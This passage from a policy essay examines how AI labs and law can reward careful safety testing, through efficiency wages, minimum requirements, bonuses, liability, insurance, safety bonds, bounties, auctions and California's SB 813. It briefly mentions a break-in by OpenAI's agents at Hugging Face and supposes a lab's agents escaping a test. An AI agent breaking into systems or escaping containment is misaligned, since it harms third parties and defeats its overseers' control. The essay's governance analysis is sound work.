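where w is his pay, w₀ is his income while out of work and e is what the effort costs him, all per year. The letter q is the rate at which the employer catches slackers, a is the rate at which people out of work find jobs, b is the rate at which workers lose jobs for other reasons, and r is the interest rate. The last term is the premium that makes slacking too risky. It rises when slackers are hard to catch (low q) or new jobs are easy to find (high a).

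Suppose careful work takes a researcher effort worth $100,000 a year, with b = 0.2 and r = 0.05. If he skips required tests, his managers notice after about ten weeks on average (q = 5). If he runs the tests half-heartedly, his managers take 20 years on average to notice (q = 0.05). For simplicity, assume that both save him the same effort.

| Average time to find a new job | Premium that deters skipping tests | Premium that deters half-hearted tests |
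|---|---|---|
| One year | $25,000 | $2.5 million |
| One month | $245,000 | $24.5 million |
| One week | $1.05 million | $104.5 million |

Brookings' *Researchers United?*, an essay by a venture capitalist who invests in AI, mentions pay packages of $5 million or more a year for standout researchers. In this example, a researcher earning $5 million a year wouldn't risk skipping tests even if he could find a new job within a week. But he would run them half-heartedly unless finding a new job would take many months, which it probably wouldn't. The essay quotes one technologist's estimate that perhaps 100 people in the world once knew how to build a state-of-the-art model. That number has since grown, but so has the number of companies trying to hire them.

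The model leaves out some of the ways dismissal can hurt a researcher. He may forfeit unvested shares, lose colleagues he likes, or have to leave the country if his visa depends on the job. Rival laboratories might also avoid someone dismissed for breaking safety rules, though one in a hurry may accept a tester who works fast.

The employer suffers too, because if Alder needs six months to replace the researcher, its chief executive will be reluctant to dismiss him for anything short of a scandal, and the researcher knows this. Brookings cites the events of 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive and staff forced his return by threatening to leave en masse. Researchers with that much power could use it to demand better safety work or to resist it.

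### When imposing a minimum backfires

A leader who can't rely on dismissing staff might at least set a minimum requirement, such as 20 hours of testing for each risk. In *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006), the economists Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld tested how people react to a minimum. They paired students in Switzerland as a "principal" and an "agent". The agent received 120 points and could give some to the principal, who got two points for each one given. Beforehand, the principal chose whether to require a minimum amount. Agents stated what they would give in either case.

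| Minimum available to the principal | Average gift when left free | Average gift when the principal imposed the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25.1 | 12.2 |
| 10 | 23.0 | 17.5 |
| 20 | 17.4 | 25.4 |

A selfish agent gives nothing unless forced, so a minimum makes him give more. But many agents were willing to give far more than 5 or 10 points, and they gave less when the principal imposed a minimum that low. Most principals seem to have expected this, since about seven in ten chose not to impose a minimum of 5 or 10. The minimum of 20 raised the average because it forced the selfish agents to give enough to make up for what the generous ones withheld.

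The agents seem to have resented the distrust more than the restriction. They gave more when the experimenters set a minimum of 10 than when the principal chose to impose it. If so, a testing rule that comes from a law, or that applies to every team, should cause less resentment than one a manager creates for a team she distrusts.

Later experiments found weaker effects. Anthony Ziegelmeyer, Katrin Schmelz and Matteo Ploner (2012) repeated the two lower-minimum treatments four times with 476 participants. They still found hidden costs of control, but these were usually too small to cancel out its benefit. Wendelin Schnedler and Radovan Vadovic (2011) found that people resist control less when they see it as legitimate.

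A student giving points to a stranger is also in a very different position from a researcher with a career, who may welcome a minimum that stops her manager from cutting her testing time. The evidence gives Alder no reason to drop two-person approval for access to the weights, but it does suggest caution about low minimums for work that depends on goodwill. If Alder requires 20 hours from a tester who would have spent 60, it may get fewer hours than if it had set no minimum.

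### When staff care more than their leaders

In the examples so far, the leader wants more safety than her staff. *Ten people on the inside* (2025), by Buck Shlegeris, who heads the AI safety group Redwood Research, considers a company where some of the staff want more safety than the leaders. The company is in a hurry. It talks about AI risk but doesn't take seriously the danger that its own models might work against it. About ten employees take that danger seriously, but they have little influence. Their best hope is to make it easier for the company to let them keep working than to fire them.

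The ten safety staff could put safeguards in place that need few resources, gather evidence of danger or do research that more careful companies can use. Shlegeris thinks a loosely run company might give them about 3% of its computing power, and that their safeguards must barely inconvenience colleagues. On this view, an employee at a company with few safety staff may do more good by staying than by resigning.

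Critics who have worked inside AI companies doubt that safeguards can be added without slowing staff down. They argue that almost any change to a large system makes somebody's work harder, and that a company in a hurry won't risk breaking something that works. One of them made an exception for monitoring that checks the company's internal use of its models after the fact, since nobody has to wait for it.

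The critics also thought 3% of the computing power was far too generous. Ten people among 1,000 researchers would be 1% of the staff, and one critic guessed that they would get 0.3% of the computing power, because the company values their work less. If the company spends $10 billion a year on computing, 0.3% is $30 million, compared with $300 million at 3%. The critic still thought 0.3% was enough for useful research. A harder problem may be that the ten have to be unusually good at office politics, a skill they weren't hired for. The company could also stop them from publishing evidence that makes it look dangerous.

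The people who ran OpenAI's Superalignment team had a similar experience. *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously* (Salib, 2024) recounts that when Jan Leike, who co-led the team, resigned in May 2024, he wrote that it had been "struggling for compute" and that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products". The team was official, had a public promise of resources and included OpenAI's chief scientist, so ten people without those advantages could expect less support.

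Supervision does little good for staff like these. They need computing power, access to the models and protection when they disagree. The EU Code of Practice requires some of this. Kodama and Chen explain that signatories must let staff openly challenge decisions about risk. But a company can hear a challenge and still release the model.

### Changing what staff gain from careful work

Supervising staff more closely adds little once the main rules are in place. A leader can instead try to make careful work worthwhile for staff, or give them the means to do it.

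Microsoft tied pay to security after Chinese hackers used weaknesses in its systems to read US government email in 2023. In June 2024 its president, Brad Smith, told Congress that cybersecurity would determine one third of the individual-performance part of senior leaders' bonuses. The company also made security part of every employee's performance review. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, asked the board to cut his own cash bonus for that year, and received $5.2 million instead of $10.7 million.

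It is hard to tell whether the bonuses improved Microsoft's security, because the company also assigned the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers to security work. Attackers exploited flaws in its SharePoint software in July 2025, after a first fix proved incomplete, but one incident can't show that the bonuses failed.

A bad measure can make such a scheme useless. In 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers. The US Chemical Safety Board found that safety had counted for 10% of the site's bonus scheme and cost-cutting for 50%. The scheme measured safety by recordable injuries, such as cuts and falls, which are a poor guide to the risk that a refinery will explode. A laboratory that paid bonuses for completed evaluations would make the same mistake.

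Anthropic's governance commitments do not link pay to safety. In December 2025, OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness at a base salary of $550,000 plus equity (SiliconANGLE, 2025). The job included setting risk thresholds and deciding when a release needed more safeguards. Equity gives its holder a personal stake in the company's growth, and therefore a reason to be lenient. Replacing the equity with a larger fixed salary would remove that conflict, though it might attract fewer candidates.

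Promotion may be more useful than bonuses, because it can depend on judgement. A senior researcher can read a colleague's notes and tell whether she looked hard for safety problems, even if she found none. A promotion committee can act on that impression, although a court couldn't. Promotion is vulnerable to favouritism, however, and staff have to believe that the committee would promote someone whose findings delayed a release.

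**Deferred pay.** Weak testing is often discovered late, so a company can hold back part of a tester's pay until the model has been in use for some time. Suppose 10% of shallow tests and 2% of thorough ones miss a serious flaw that emerges within three years. If a tester loses $1 million of deferred pay whenever that happens, testing shallowly raises her expected loss by $80,000. That is less than the $100,000 of effort it saves her in the earlier example, so Alder would have to hold back more than $1.25 million. British regulators have required banks to defer senior managers' bonuses since the 2008 financial crisis, but they changed so many other rules at the same time that the effect of deferral is hard to isolate.

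Deferral also gives leaders leverage over potential critics. In May 2024 it emerged that OpenAI had told departing staff they could lose shares they had already earned unless they signed an agreement not to disparage the company. OpenAI apologised and dropped the condition. Anthropic now promises that any non-disparagement clause it uses won't prevent people from raising safety concerns. A tester who would lose $1.25 million if anyone found a flaw also has a strong reason to keep quiet about one she finds late. A deferral scheme should therefore let her keep the money if she reports the flaw herself.

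Safety researchers need protected time and computing power, because they can't follow up an odd result if the next release takes all their hours and chips. OpenAI promised its Superalignment team 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, to be used over four years. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team had never received anything close to that share, and that the company had repeatedly turned down its requests. OpenAI had set no yearly amount and named nobody outside the company who could check whether it kept the promise. A quota would be harder to erode if the safety team controlled it directly and the board received usage figures. This would secure the resources, but it wouldn't ensure that researchers had good ideas about how to use them.

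**Authority to stop work.** The best evidence for any of these remedies comes from hospitals. 103 intensive care units in Michigan adopted a short checklist for inserting catheters into large veins. Nurses could stop a doctor who skipped a step, except in an emergency. Peter Pronovost and colleagues (2006) reported that infections fell from an average of 7.7 per 1,000 catheter-days to 1.4 within 18 months. The units changed several things at once, and the study had no control group. When English hospitals tried a similar programme, infections fell no faster than they were already falling elsewhere.

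A nurse can see whether a doctor has washed his hands, and so has clear grounds to object if he hasn't. A junior tester who wants to stop a release because the search for problems seemed inadequate has a much weaker case, and may be afraid to make it. Weeks before the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010, a confidential survey found that only about half of the workers interviewed felt they could report risky actions without reprisal, according to the New York Times.

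Leaders have less to fear from stopping work themselves. Business Today reported that during OpenAI's pause in August 2026, Amelia Glaese, its vice president of research and safety, said people could not "proceed with their workloads" until training runs met the new requirements. Such a pause gives everyone who wants to get back to work a reason to help with the safeguards, but also a reason to call them finished too early, so someone who doesn't need the training run should decide when it restarts.

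**Moving staff to safety work.** In August 2026, Anthropic moved about 150 engineers to safety work. A leader can do this within days, and it changes what people spend their time on without anyone measuring their effort. It also shows other staff that the company values safety enough to set back its products. But good engineers aren't necessarily good at finding dangerous behaviour, and those who expect to return to their old teams in three months may avoid slow, uncertain questions. No public evidence yet shows what the move achieved. Anthropic could provide some by reporting how many of the engineers were still doing safety work a year later and what they had found that the existing teams had missed.

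## Making developers pay for risk through liability, insurance and bonds

Alder's leaders have little reason to demand careful testing from their staff as long as the company gains from shallow tests. A law can change that by charging the company for the risk that remains after its safety work. If the charge falls whenever the risk falls, Alder gains from good testing even when inspectors can't tell how good the testing was.

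### Negligence and strict liability

Tort law, which lets people sue those who harm them, already imposes such a charge. Under a negligence rule, Alder pays only if the victims prove that it failed to take reasonable care, whereas under strict liability it pays for the harm it causes however careful it was.

Suppose a shallow test still saves Alder $40 million but raises the chance that its model causes a $2 billion accident from 1% to 4%. The expected harm rises from $20 million to $80 million. Under strict liability, Alder would pay an extra $60 million on average to save $40 million, so it tests properly, and no court has to examine the test. Under negligence, the shallow test costs Alder money only when victims can prove that it was shallow. An accident makes this easier to prove because it shows what the test missed, but Alder still profits on average if victims would win fewer than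 half of such cases.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) notes that courts in practice mostly judge negligence against the industry's best practices, so Alder could still defend a weak test if its rivals' tests were no better. But following custom isn't a complete defence. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1932 case in which a court faulted a tugboat's owner for having no working radio receiver on board, although most tugs had none, because a receiver cost so little compared with the cargo lost. The paper argues that courts could use voluntary AI standards in the same way, as evidence of what a reasonable developer would do.

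Strict liability affects whether a company releases a model at all. Birch tests properly but still expects to pay $20 million for accidents, so it would drop a release worth less than that. Under a negligence rule, it would owe nothing because it had tested properly, and it would go ahead.

The law professor Gabriel Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, compares frontier AI with blasting and keeping a pet tiger. American law already applies strict liability to such "abnormally dangerous" activities, which are uncommon and can badly hurt other people even when those responsible take care. Courts might not put software in that category without legislation. Even if they did, victims would still have to show that the model caused their loss, which is hard when a criminal used several models and ordinary hacking tools. In early 2025, the EU abandoned a proposed directive that would have made this easier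 to prove.

Scholars disagree about how much AI governance should rely on these rules. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung see tort law as a way to fill gaps until proper regulation is in place. Weil (2024) replies in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that tort law directly addresses the main problem, which is that developers impose risks on others without paying for them. His argument is strongest for harms that a developer could afford to pay for.

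### Charging for a catastrophe in advance

Suppose Alder is worth $20 billion and its model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe that costs $1 trillion. The expected harm is $100 million, but Alder can't lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is only $2 million. Strict liability doesn't help, because nobody could collect the other $980 billion.

Weil, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, proposes to collect the money earlier, through punitive damages, which a court adds to ordinary compensation. When a developer's system causes a smaller accident that could have gone much further, the court would charge for the catastrophe that it risked:

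damages = (chance of catastrophe × cost of catastrophe) ÷ chance of the smaller accident

If the smaller accident had a 1 in 100 chance of happening, Alder would owe $100 million ÷ 0.01, or $10 billion, each time it happened. Alder's expected payment would then be $100 million, equal to the harm it would otherwise have ignored. Weil would allow these punitive damages even without the malice or recklessness that American courts normally require.

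The proposal works only when an accident harms someone who can sue. Hugging Face could have sued over the break-in by OpenAI's agents. But if Alder's agents escaped a test and Alder caught them before they reached anyone else, nobody would have damages to sue for, however close the agents came to doing harm.

The smaller accident must also share its causes with the catastrophe. Alder might add a filter that halves the chance of the smaller accident but reduces the chance of catastrophe by only a tenth. The filter would save Alder $50 million in expected damages but remove only $10 million of expected catastrophic harm. In a discussion of his essay *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil acknowledges that companies might prevent the smaller accidents without doing much to prevent the catastrophe. He would therefore make the damages depend heavily on how far the most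 cost-effective precautions against the smaller accident also reduce the larger risk. In this example, a tenth is one fifth of a half, so the court would cut the damages to one fifth, or $2 billion. The filter would then save Alder $10 million, equal to the expected catastrophic harm it removes.

This correction prevents Alder from gaining too much from the filter, but it doesn't reward a safeguard that works only against the catastrophe. Alder would benefit from that safeguard only if it could persuade the court to use a lower chance of catastrophe, which would require proving its effort.

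**Estimating the risk.** The damages are accurate only if the court estimates the risk accurately. A 1981 study that Trout cites inferred from nuclear insurers' premiums that they expected about one serious accident in 400 reactor-years. A US government report had estimated one in 20,000, and later accident data supported the insurers' estimate. If a court underestimated the risk by the same factor of 50, Alder's damages would fall from $10 billion to $200 million. AI has far less accident data than nuclear power had.

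Courts could also charge for the same risk more than once. If five kinds of accident could each precede the catastrophe, each had a 1 in 100 chance of happening, and a court awarded $10 billion for every one, Alder would expect to pay $500 million instead of $100 million. To avoid this, courts would have to divide the damages for the catastrophe among the five kinds of accident.

**Ability to pay.** A developer worth $3 billion can't pay $10 billion in damages. With a 1 in 100 chance of the smaller accident, it would expect to lose at most $30 million, so most of the incentive would disappear. A court could restore the incentive by charging damages for a more common accident instead. If that accident had a 1 in 10 chance of happening, damages of $1 billion would be enough.

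American law would have to change before any of this could happen. Weil writes that current law greatly limits punitive damages, and the US Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards above nine times the victim's compensation would be constitutional. But if the smaller accident did $50 million of damage, Weil's formula would multiply that by 200. According to Harvard College (2026), by February 2026 he was combining these damages with strict liability and a duty to carry insurance that grows with a model's dangerous capabilities.

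### How insurers could regulate

Insurance can make up for a developer's limited assets. The insurer pays the victims, and the developer pays a yearly premium instead of facing a distant and uncertain loss. A company that expects to escape its largest debts through bankruptcy won't buy this cover voluntarily, so the law has to require it.

But insurance also weakens the incentive that liability creates. If Alder had full cover and a fixed premium, the $2 billion accident would cost it nothing more, and it would go back to shallow testing. To prevent this, the insurer could make Alder pay the first part of any loss. Shallow testing raises the chance of an accident by 3 percentage points, so Alder would have to bear about $1.33 billion of the loss for the increase in its expected losses to match the $40 million it saves. Alternatively, the insurer could monitor how Alder tests.

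An insurer that monitors Alder faces the same difficulty as a regulator, but it can act on a well-founded suspicion without proving anything to a court. It can raise the premium at renewal, refuse cover, or exclude a risk that it thinks Alder handles badly. It can also set conditions, as cyber insurers do when they require customers to use a second proof of identity at login. Trout cites a study of American drivers who let their insurers monitor them in return for a possible discount. These drivers were already safer than average, and became 30% safer once monitored.

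Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, asks when insurers' efforts to reduce risk outweigh the carelessness that insurance encourages. He thinks these efforts are most promising for rare, catastrophic accidents that hurt people other than an AI company's customers, because customers already punish companies for everyday faults. Insurers make more effort when they cover a few large companies for large sums, specialise in one industry, and don't have to share the benefits of their safety research with competitors. They also need the law to be stable.

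Clear and strict liability matters because a liability insurer can save money by preventing victims from winning their claims as well as by preventing accidents. Trout reports that some insurers have helped clients bury damaging records or complete box-checking exercises. If Alder's insurer advised it to keep no notes on failed tests, its liability might fall while the danger grew. Strict liability makes this advice less valuable, because victims don't have to prove that Alder was careless, which is what they would need the notes for.

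#### Can large developers pay?

Trout tested whether developers are judgment-proof by asking whether they could pay a $20 billion bill for an accident, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover. Based on the companies' finances in mid-2025, he found it extremely unlikely that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta or Amazon would be unable to pay, but entirely plausible that many start-ups would be. He thought OpenAI and Anthropic might be able to raise the money, unless the accident frightened their investors away.

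Both companies have since grown much larger. Trout put Anthropic's annualised revenue at about $2 billion, whereas Reuters reported in August 2026, citing a source, that it had passed $65 billion. A $20 billion bill would therefore strain them less now than it would have then. But even the largest developers would probably be judgment-proof in the $1 trillion catastrophe, since Trout puts their net assets in the hundreds of billions.

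Trout had expected developers' inability to pay to be the main problem, but concluded that it wasn't. He doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave very differently if his company had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents. He gives more weight to the race for customers, overconfident founders, and the way one company's safety research benefits its rivals. An insurer could counter these pressures by requiring the same minimum precautions from every developer and paying for research they all need.

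Trout therefore recommends a narrow requirement. A few frontier developers would each carry at least $2 billion of insurance for named catastrophes, and insurers could not exclude those risks. A developer could not meet the requirement through a captive, an insurance company that it owns. Trout expects ordinary insurers to refuse such large policies, so governments would encourage developers to set up a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. Governments would also threaten to make the insurance industry form a pool if the developers didn't set up the mutual. He thinks a broad requirement with $100 million limits and many exclusions would achieve little.

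### What nuclear insurers did

Nuclear power is the closest precedent for insuring a rare catastrophe. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required American plants to carry insurance and capped their liability. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, plant owners now pay for $500 million of private liability cover, and the total available after an accident exceeds $16 billion. Since 1975 the law has required every operator to contribute when damages from an accident exceed the plant's own cover. Kierans and colleagues point out that capping liability does not reduce the damage an accident causes.

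American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance companies, sells the private liability cover. It employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and charges those that score badly a higher premium. Even so, a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down in 1979.

Operators then founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which sends experienced staff from other plants to inspect each member. They had learned that one company's accident could turn the public against all of them. The NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* calls this self-regulation through peer review and notes that members gave INPO ample authority to pressure them. INPO once helped force out the leaders of a plant's owner by passing damaging information to the government.

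Trout, drawing on Gudgel (2023), in *Insurance and the public–private management of risk at US commercial nuclear power*, reports that INPO's inspections also influence the premiums of Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual that admits only INPO members. But NEIL mainly insures operators against damage to their own plants and lost production. The insurer that covers liability for harm to the public bases its surcharge on its own inspections. Its scores correlate with INPO's safety index, which suggests that the two sets of inspectors notice similar things, but isn't evidence that INPO's peer ratings determine the liability surcharge.

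NEIL has strong reasons to prevent accidents. According to the rating agency AM Best, it has its own panel of nuclear engineers and can bill members retrospectively for ten times their annual premium. Each operator can therefore lose money if another is careless. Trout implies that operators formed a mutual only after Three Mile Island, but the World Nuclear Association's *Liability for Nuclear Damage* traces NEIL's forerunner to 1973.

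We can't tell how much of the nuclear industry's later safety record is due to insurance, because plants also answered to a government regulator that could close them, and INPO relied mainly on peer pressure. AI developers would be harder to insure because an inspector can return to the same reactor for decades, while a developer may replace its model before its policy is renewed.

### AI insurance on the market

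By late 2025, insurers had begun to sell cover for small and medium AI accidents, such as those caused by a faulty product. Trout lists insurance from specialist start-ups such as Armilla AI and Testudo, and from established companies including Munich Re and Chubb. Existing policies for professional errors, general liability and cyberattacks might also pay for some AI failures, even if they don't mention AI.

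Other insurers were trying to avoid these risks. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, was preparing exclusions for generative AI. Catastrophes were already largely uninsured, because policies almost always excluded warlike acts, nuclear harm and the failure of critical infrastructure, and capped the payout on any one claim. Trout's conversations with insurers suggested that a few might cover several hundred million dollars of catastrophic AI risk for an annual premium of 6% to 10% of that sum, but hardly any would cover much more than $500 million.

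### Safety bonds

A developer could instead deposit money before releasing a model and get the money back if no harm occurs. American law similarly requires coal mining companies to post a bond, which the government can spend on restoring the land if the company doesn't.

For the same accident, the bond would have to exceed $1.33 billion to make a shallow test unprofitable. A bond doesn't require anyone to judge Alder's effort, and the money is there even if the company later goes bankrupt. But if Alder could earn 5 percentage points more on that money than the bond pays, it would lose about $67 million a year, more than the proper test costs. Birch would lose the same amount even though it takes every precaution. A third party could guarantee the bond for a fee, but it would need to judge how risky Alder was, just as an insurer does.

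Choosing when to return a bond is difficult because thieves might copy a model's weights in the first year and use them in the fourth. If the state holds the money for five years, a company's bonds for several models will overlap, which large companies can afford more easily than small ones. The state also has to decide what counts as harm and whose model caused it, so bonds have the same causation problem as liability.

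### Fine-insured bounties

Bounties could help an enforcer prove breaches that it would otherwise miss. The economist Robin Hanson suggested combining them with compulsory insurance. The law would set a very large fine for a breach, whoever proved it would receive the fine, and every company would have to carry insurance that guaranteed payment. The insurer would then have a reason to check its customers before a bounty hunter did.

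Suppose the fine for a shallow test is $1 billion. If the regulator can prove only 2% of cases, Alder expects to lose $20 million and still saves $40 million. If the reward persuades insiders to bring evidence and the regulator can then prove 10% of cases, the expected fine rises to $100 million and Alder tests properly. The reward only helps where evidence exists, so an insider might hand over a message in which a manager ordered testers to stop early, but not proof that a tester lacked curiosity.

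Under American law, people who expose fraud against the government can usually receive 15% to 30% of the money recovered. *Making It Global*, from Extinction Bounties, a site that campaigns for paying informants, goes much further. It suggests that the United States could apply the fines to anyone who does business with its citizens, wherever the breach took place, and that international insurers would then spread the same standards abroad. Other governments might see the payments as a reward for stealing their companies' secrets.

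An employee with proof could also sell her silence to Alder. If she has a 40% chance of winning the $1 billion, her claim is worth $400 million, and Alder might prefer to pay her that amount privately. Alder would still lose money, but the regulator would never learn about the dangerous model. The law would have to criminalize such deals and reward a second informant for exposing them.

### Who pays, and how each measure could be abused

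Developers will pass some of the cost to customers through higher prices and some to shareholders and staff. The table lists the other main costs and the most obvious abuses.

| Measure | Who else may bear the cost | Possible abuse |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | Victims, if the developer goes bankrupt | The developer moves risky work to a subsidiary with few assets |
| Near-miss damages | Careful developers, if courts overestimate the risk | Lawyers present an ordinary accident as a near-catastrophe |
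| Compulsory insurance | Taxpayers, for losses above the policy limit | The developer gets lenient cover from an insurer it controls |
| Safety bond | Careful developers, which lose the use of their money | The developer hides an accident until it gets the bond back, or the state invents a reason to keep it |
| Fine-insured bounty | Other insured companies, through higher premiums | An employee encourages a breach in order to report it |

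A legislature can prevent some of these abuses fairly easily. It could make parent companies liable for their subsidiaries. It could also send part of any near-miss damages to the public instead of the plaintiff, as some American states already do with punitive damages, so that the plaintiff's lawyers would have less to gain from exaggerating.

### When there is nobody left to pay

No court could collect damages after human extinction, so the threat of a lawsuit can't deter developers from risking it. Near-miss damages, premiums and bonds partly avoid this problem by charging developers beforehand. Trout adds that precautions against smaller catastrophes should also reduce the risk of extinction, to the extent that both have the same causes. He accepts that no commercial insurer could cover extinction, and suggests that a government could charge developers a premium for it, which would work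 like a tax on risk.

However, Weil's formula can produce impossibly large sums. If we value each of 8 billion lives at $10 million, a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction amounts to $8 trillion of expected harm. The formula would then require $800 trillion in damages for a related accident that had a 1 in 100 chance of happening, which is more than all the wealth in the world. A government that believed those figures should forbid the model rather than charge for its risk. Near-miss damages would also fail against a model that behaved well until it was able to do irreversible harm, because no smaller accident would come first.

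### When liability discourages disclosure

Like fines, liability can discourage a company from looking for dangers or recording them, because a plaintiff could use a report that predicted an accident as strong evidence against the company.

Kierans and colleagues argue that good records can protect a responsible developer. They cite research on nuclear security in which judges, attorneys and insurers confirmed that thorough documentation could reduce a company's liability and help it get insurance. Under a negligence rule, this argument is strong for Birch, because its records show that it took care, but weak for Alder, whose records would show that it did not.

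Strict liability removes that reason for hiding poor tests, because Alder would owe the same compensation whatever the records showed. But near-miss damages bring back a reason to hide research, because the court has to estimate how likely the catastrophe was. If Alder's own scientists had put the chance at 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, their memo could raise the damages from $10 billion to $100 billion.

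A legislature could keep some safety research out of court. American law already bars lawyers from using the National Transportation Safety Board's official accident reports in lawsuits for damages, although they can usually still obtain the underlying facts. A similar rule for AI could protect the analysis that a developer shares promptly with a regulator. Victims could still use the developer's logs and question its staff. Without that analysis, though, the court would need an independent expert to estimate the chance of catastrophe, and that expert would know less about the model than the developer's own scientists.

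## Rewarding safety work beyond the minimum

Damages and premiums make a developer pay for the risk that remains after its safety work. A government can also pay for safety work, so that a developer earns more with each improvement beyond the legal minimum. But someone has to measure the improvement, and a company like Alder will aim to do well on whatever they measure.

### An auction for safer models

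Bornstein, Che and colleagues (2024), in *Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence*, propose that developers compete for a reward. The rules are simple:

1. The regulator sets a minimum safety score and announces a premium, such as a tax credit or a faster review.
2. Each developer decides how much to spend on making its model safer, then submits the model. It can't recover the money if it loses, which makes this an "all-pay" auction.
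3. The regulator scores every model and bars those below the minimum.
4. It pairs the remaining models at random. Developers may release both models in a pair, but only the one with the higher score earns the premium.

Without the premium, a developer has no reason to go past the minimum. If reaching it costs $50 million, spending $60 million buys the same permission to release, so every developer that enters spends exactly $50 million.

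To see how the premium changes this, suppose it is worth anywhere from nothing to $100 million to each developer, with every value equally likely, and that each knows only its own value. Birch values it at $60 million. If its rivals follow the strategy that Bornstein and colleagues derive, Birch has these choices:

| Birch's spending above the minimum | Chance of winning the premium | Average gain |
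|---|---|---|
| $0 | 0% | $0 |
| $12.5 million | 50% | $17.5 million |
| $18 million | 60% | $18 million |
| $24.5 million | 70% | $17.5 million |
| $50 million | 100% | $10 million |

Birch does best by spending an extra $18 million. In general, a developer that values the premium at v should spend this much above the minimum:

vF(v) − ∫₀ᵛ F(z)dz

where F(z) is the chance that a rival values the premium at less than z. For Birch, vF(v) is $36 million, its average winnings, and the integral is the $18 million that it keeps as profit.

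Bornstein and colleagues prove that every participant exceeds the minimum, though some barely do. A developer that values the premium at $10 million would spend only $500,000 extra.

In calculations for two assumed spreads of values, the auction raised average spending by up to 20% and the share of developers taking part by up to 15%, compared with a plain minimum. It hardly changed participation when the minimum was very cheap or very expensive to reach. In 100,000 simulated contests, a developer did worse if it departed from the predicted strategy. These results check the mathematics, but no real company took part, and spending 20% more may not make models 20% safer.

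The auction works only if higher spending reliably produces a safer model. As evidence that it does, Bornstein and colleagues trained image classifiers on sets of faces in which one racial group was scarce. Raising that group's share from 5% to 50% cut a measure of unfairness from 22.6 to 9.4. But this kind of unfairness has a known remedy and an agreed measure, while there is no agreed way to measure how well a company searched for dangers it hadn't thought of.

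The proposal also assumes that the regulator can give each model one trustworthy score. Bornstein and colleagues leave the scoring method for future work, though they suggest access to the model, audits and the threat of legal action. They cite the Future of Life Institute's index as proof that scoring is practical, but the index's compilers can't verify much of what companies tell them. If Alder can raise its score more cheaply with paperwork than with better testing, the premium will encourage it to produce paperwork instead of improving its tests.

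Taxpayers would fund a tax credit for safety work beyond the minimum. Rewarding that work with a faster review costs them less, but it gives the least scrutiny to whichever company has best learned to score well. A contest for the reward also discourages developers from sharing safety methods, because a rival could use them to win.

### Private regulators and California's SB 813

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed a "regulatory market". The government would license private regulators, require each developer to hire one, and judge the regulators by their results. Competition might lead regulators to find better ways of testing models, but it might also lead them to be too lenient with the developers that hire them, as the auditors in Gujarat were with their customers.

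*Both eyes open* (2023) models two ways for the government to pay these regulators and finds that paying them only when they catch unsafe behaviour destabilises the market. Suppose a private regulator spends $5 million a year on testers and earns $20 million for each dangerous model it catches. If it catches one every two years, it makes a profit of $5 million a year. If its success deters developers from unsafe behaviour, it may catch only one every ten years. It then loses $3 million a year and has to dismiss its testers, so developers can return to unsafe behaviour with less risk of being caught.

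In the model in *Both eyes open*, the scheme that works pays private regulators by default and withholds payment only if they miss unsafe behaviour. They can then afford to keep looking even when there is little to find. But someone has to discover what they missed, so the paper concludes that the government must still watch the market closely.

California has adopted a much weaker version. On September 9, 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, which lets auditors with proven expertise become "independent verification organizations". Along with it, he signed AB 1405, which creates the state's registry of AI auditors, according to CIO Dive. The office of Senator McNerney, the author of SB 813, says the framework is voluntary and takes effect on January 1. The state's Government Operations Agency has until January 1, 2028 to write the criteria for choosing these organizations and the procedures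 for suspending them.

The final text of *SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026) doesn't require developers to hire a verifier. A developer that hires one may pay market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result. This rules out the crudest form of bribery, but the developer can still choose a lenient verifier and hire it again the next year.

Verified developers get no legal immunity. If someone sues over harm caused by an AI system, the fact that an auditor followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". A developer can show the court the audit as evidence of care, but the court can still find that the developer was careless.

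CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), which tracks the bill's changes, shows that an earlier version offered certified developers more. It would have given them a "rebuttable presumption" of reasonable care in lawsuits over injury or property damage, meaning the court would have assumed they had been careful until the victims proved otherwise. The legislature removed this provision.

The presumption would have given developers a strong reason to seek certification but little reason to do more than pass, because a company that barely qualified would have received the same protection as one that tested far more thoroughly. The final law does not protect a company that passed a weak audit, but it also offers developers hardly any reward. A developer might still want an audit to impress customers, insurers or a jury.

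*Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) argues for certification but acknowledges that certification may not change companies' behaviour if buyers don't care enough. It notes, however, that labels become powerful in other industries when law and market pressure support them. Connecticut is trying out verification organisations under a law signed in June 2026. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) warns that if states make such checks compulsory without designing the institutions well, the industry may capture those institutions.

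### Safe harbours for companies that report their own faults

A safe harbour reduces or removes penalties for companies that meet stated conditions. The discount for reported incidents described earlier rewards a company for admitting problems it already knows about, but a safe harbour can also reward it for looking for problems it hasn't yet found.

The US Environmental Protection Agency reduces fines for companies that report and correct their own violations. If a company finds a violation through a systematic audit, reports it within 21 days and corrects it promptly, the agency waives the part of the fine that reflects the seriousness of the breach. If the company meets the other conditions but discovered the violation by chance, the agency cuts that part by 75%. The agency can still collect whatever the company saved by breaking the rule, and the policy excludes repeated violations and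 those that caused serious harm.

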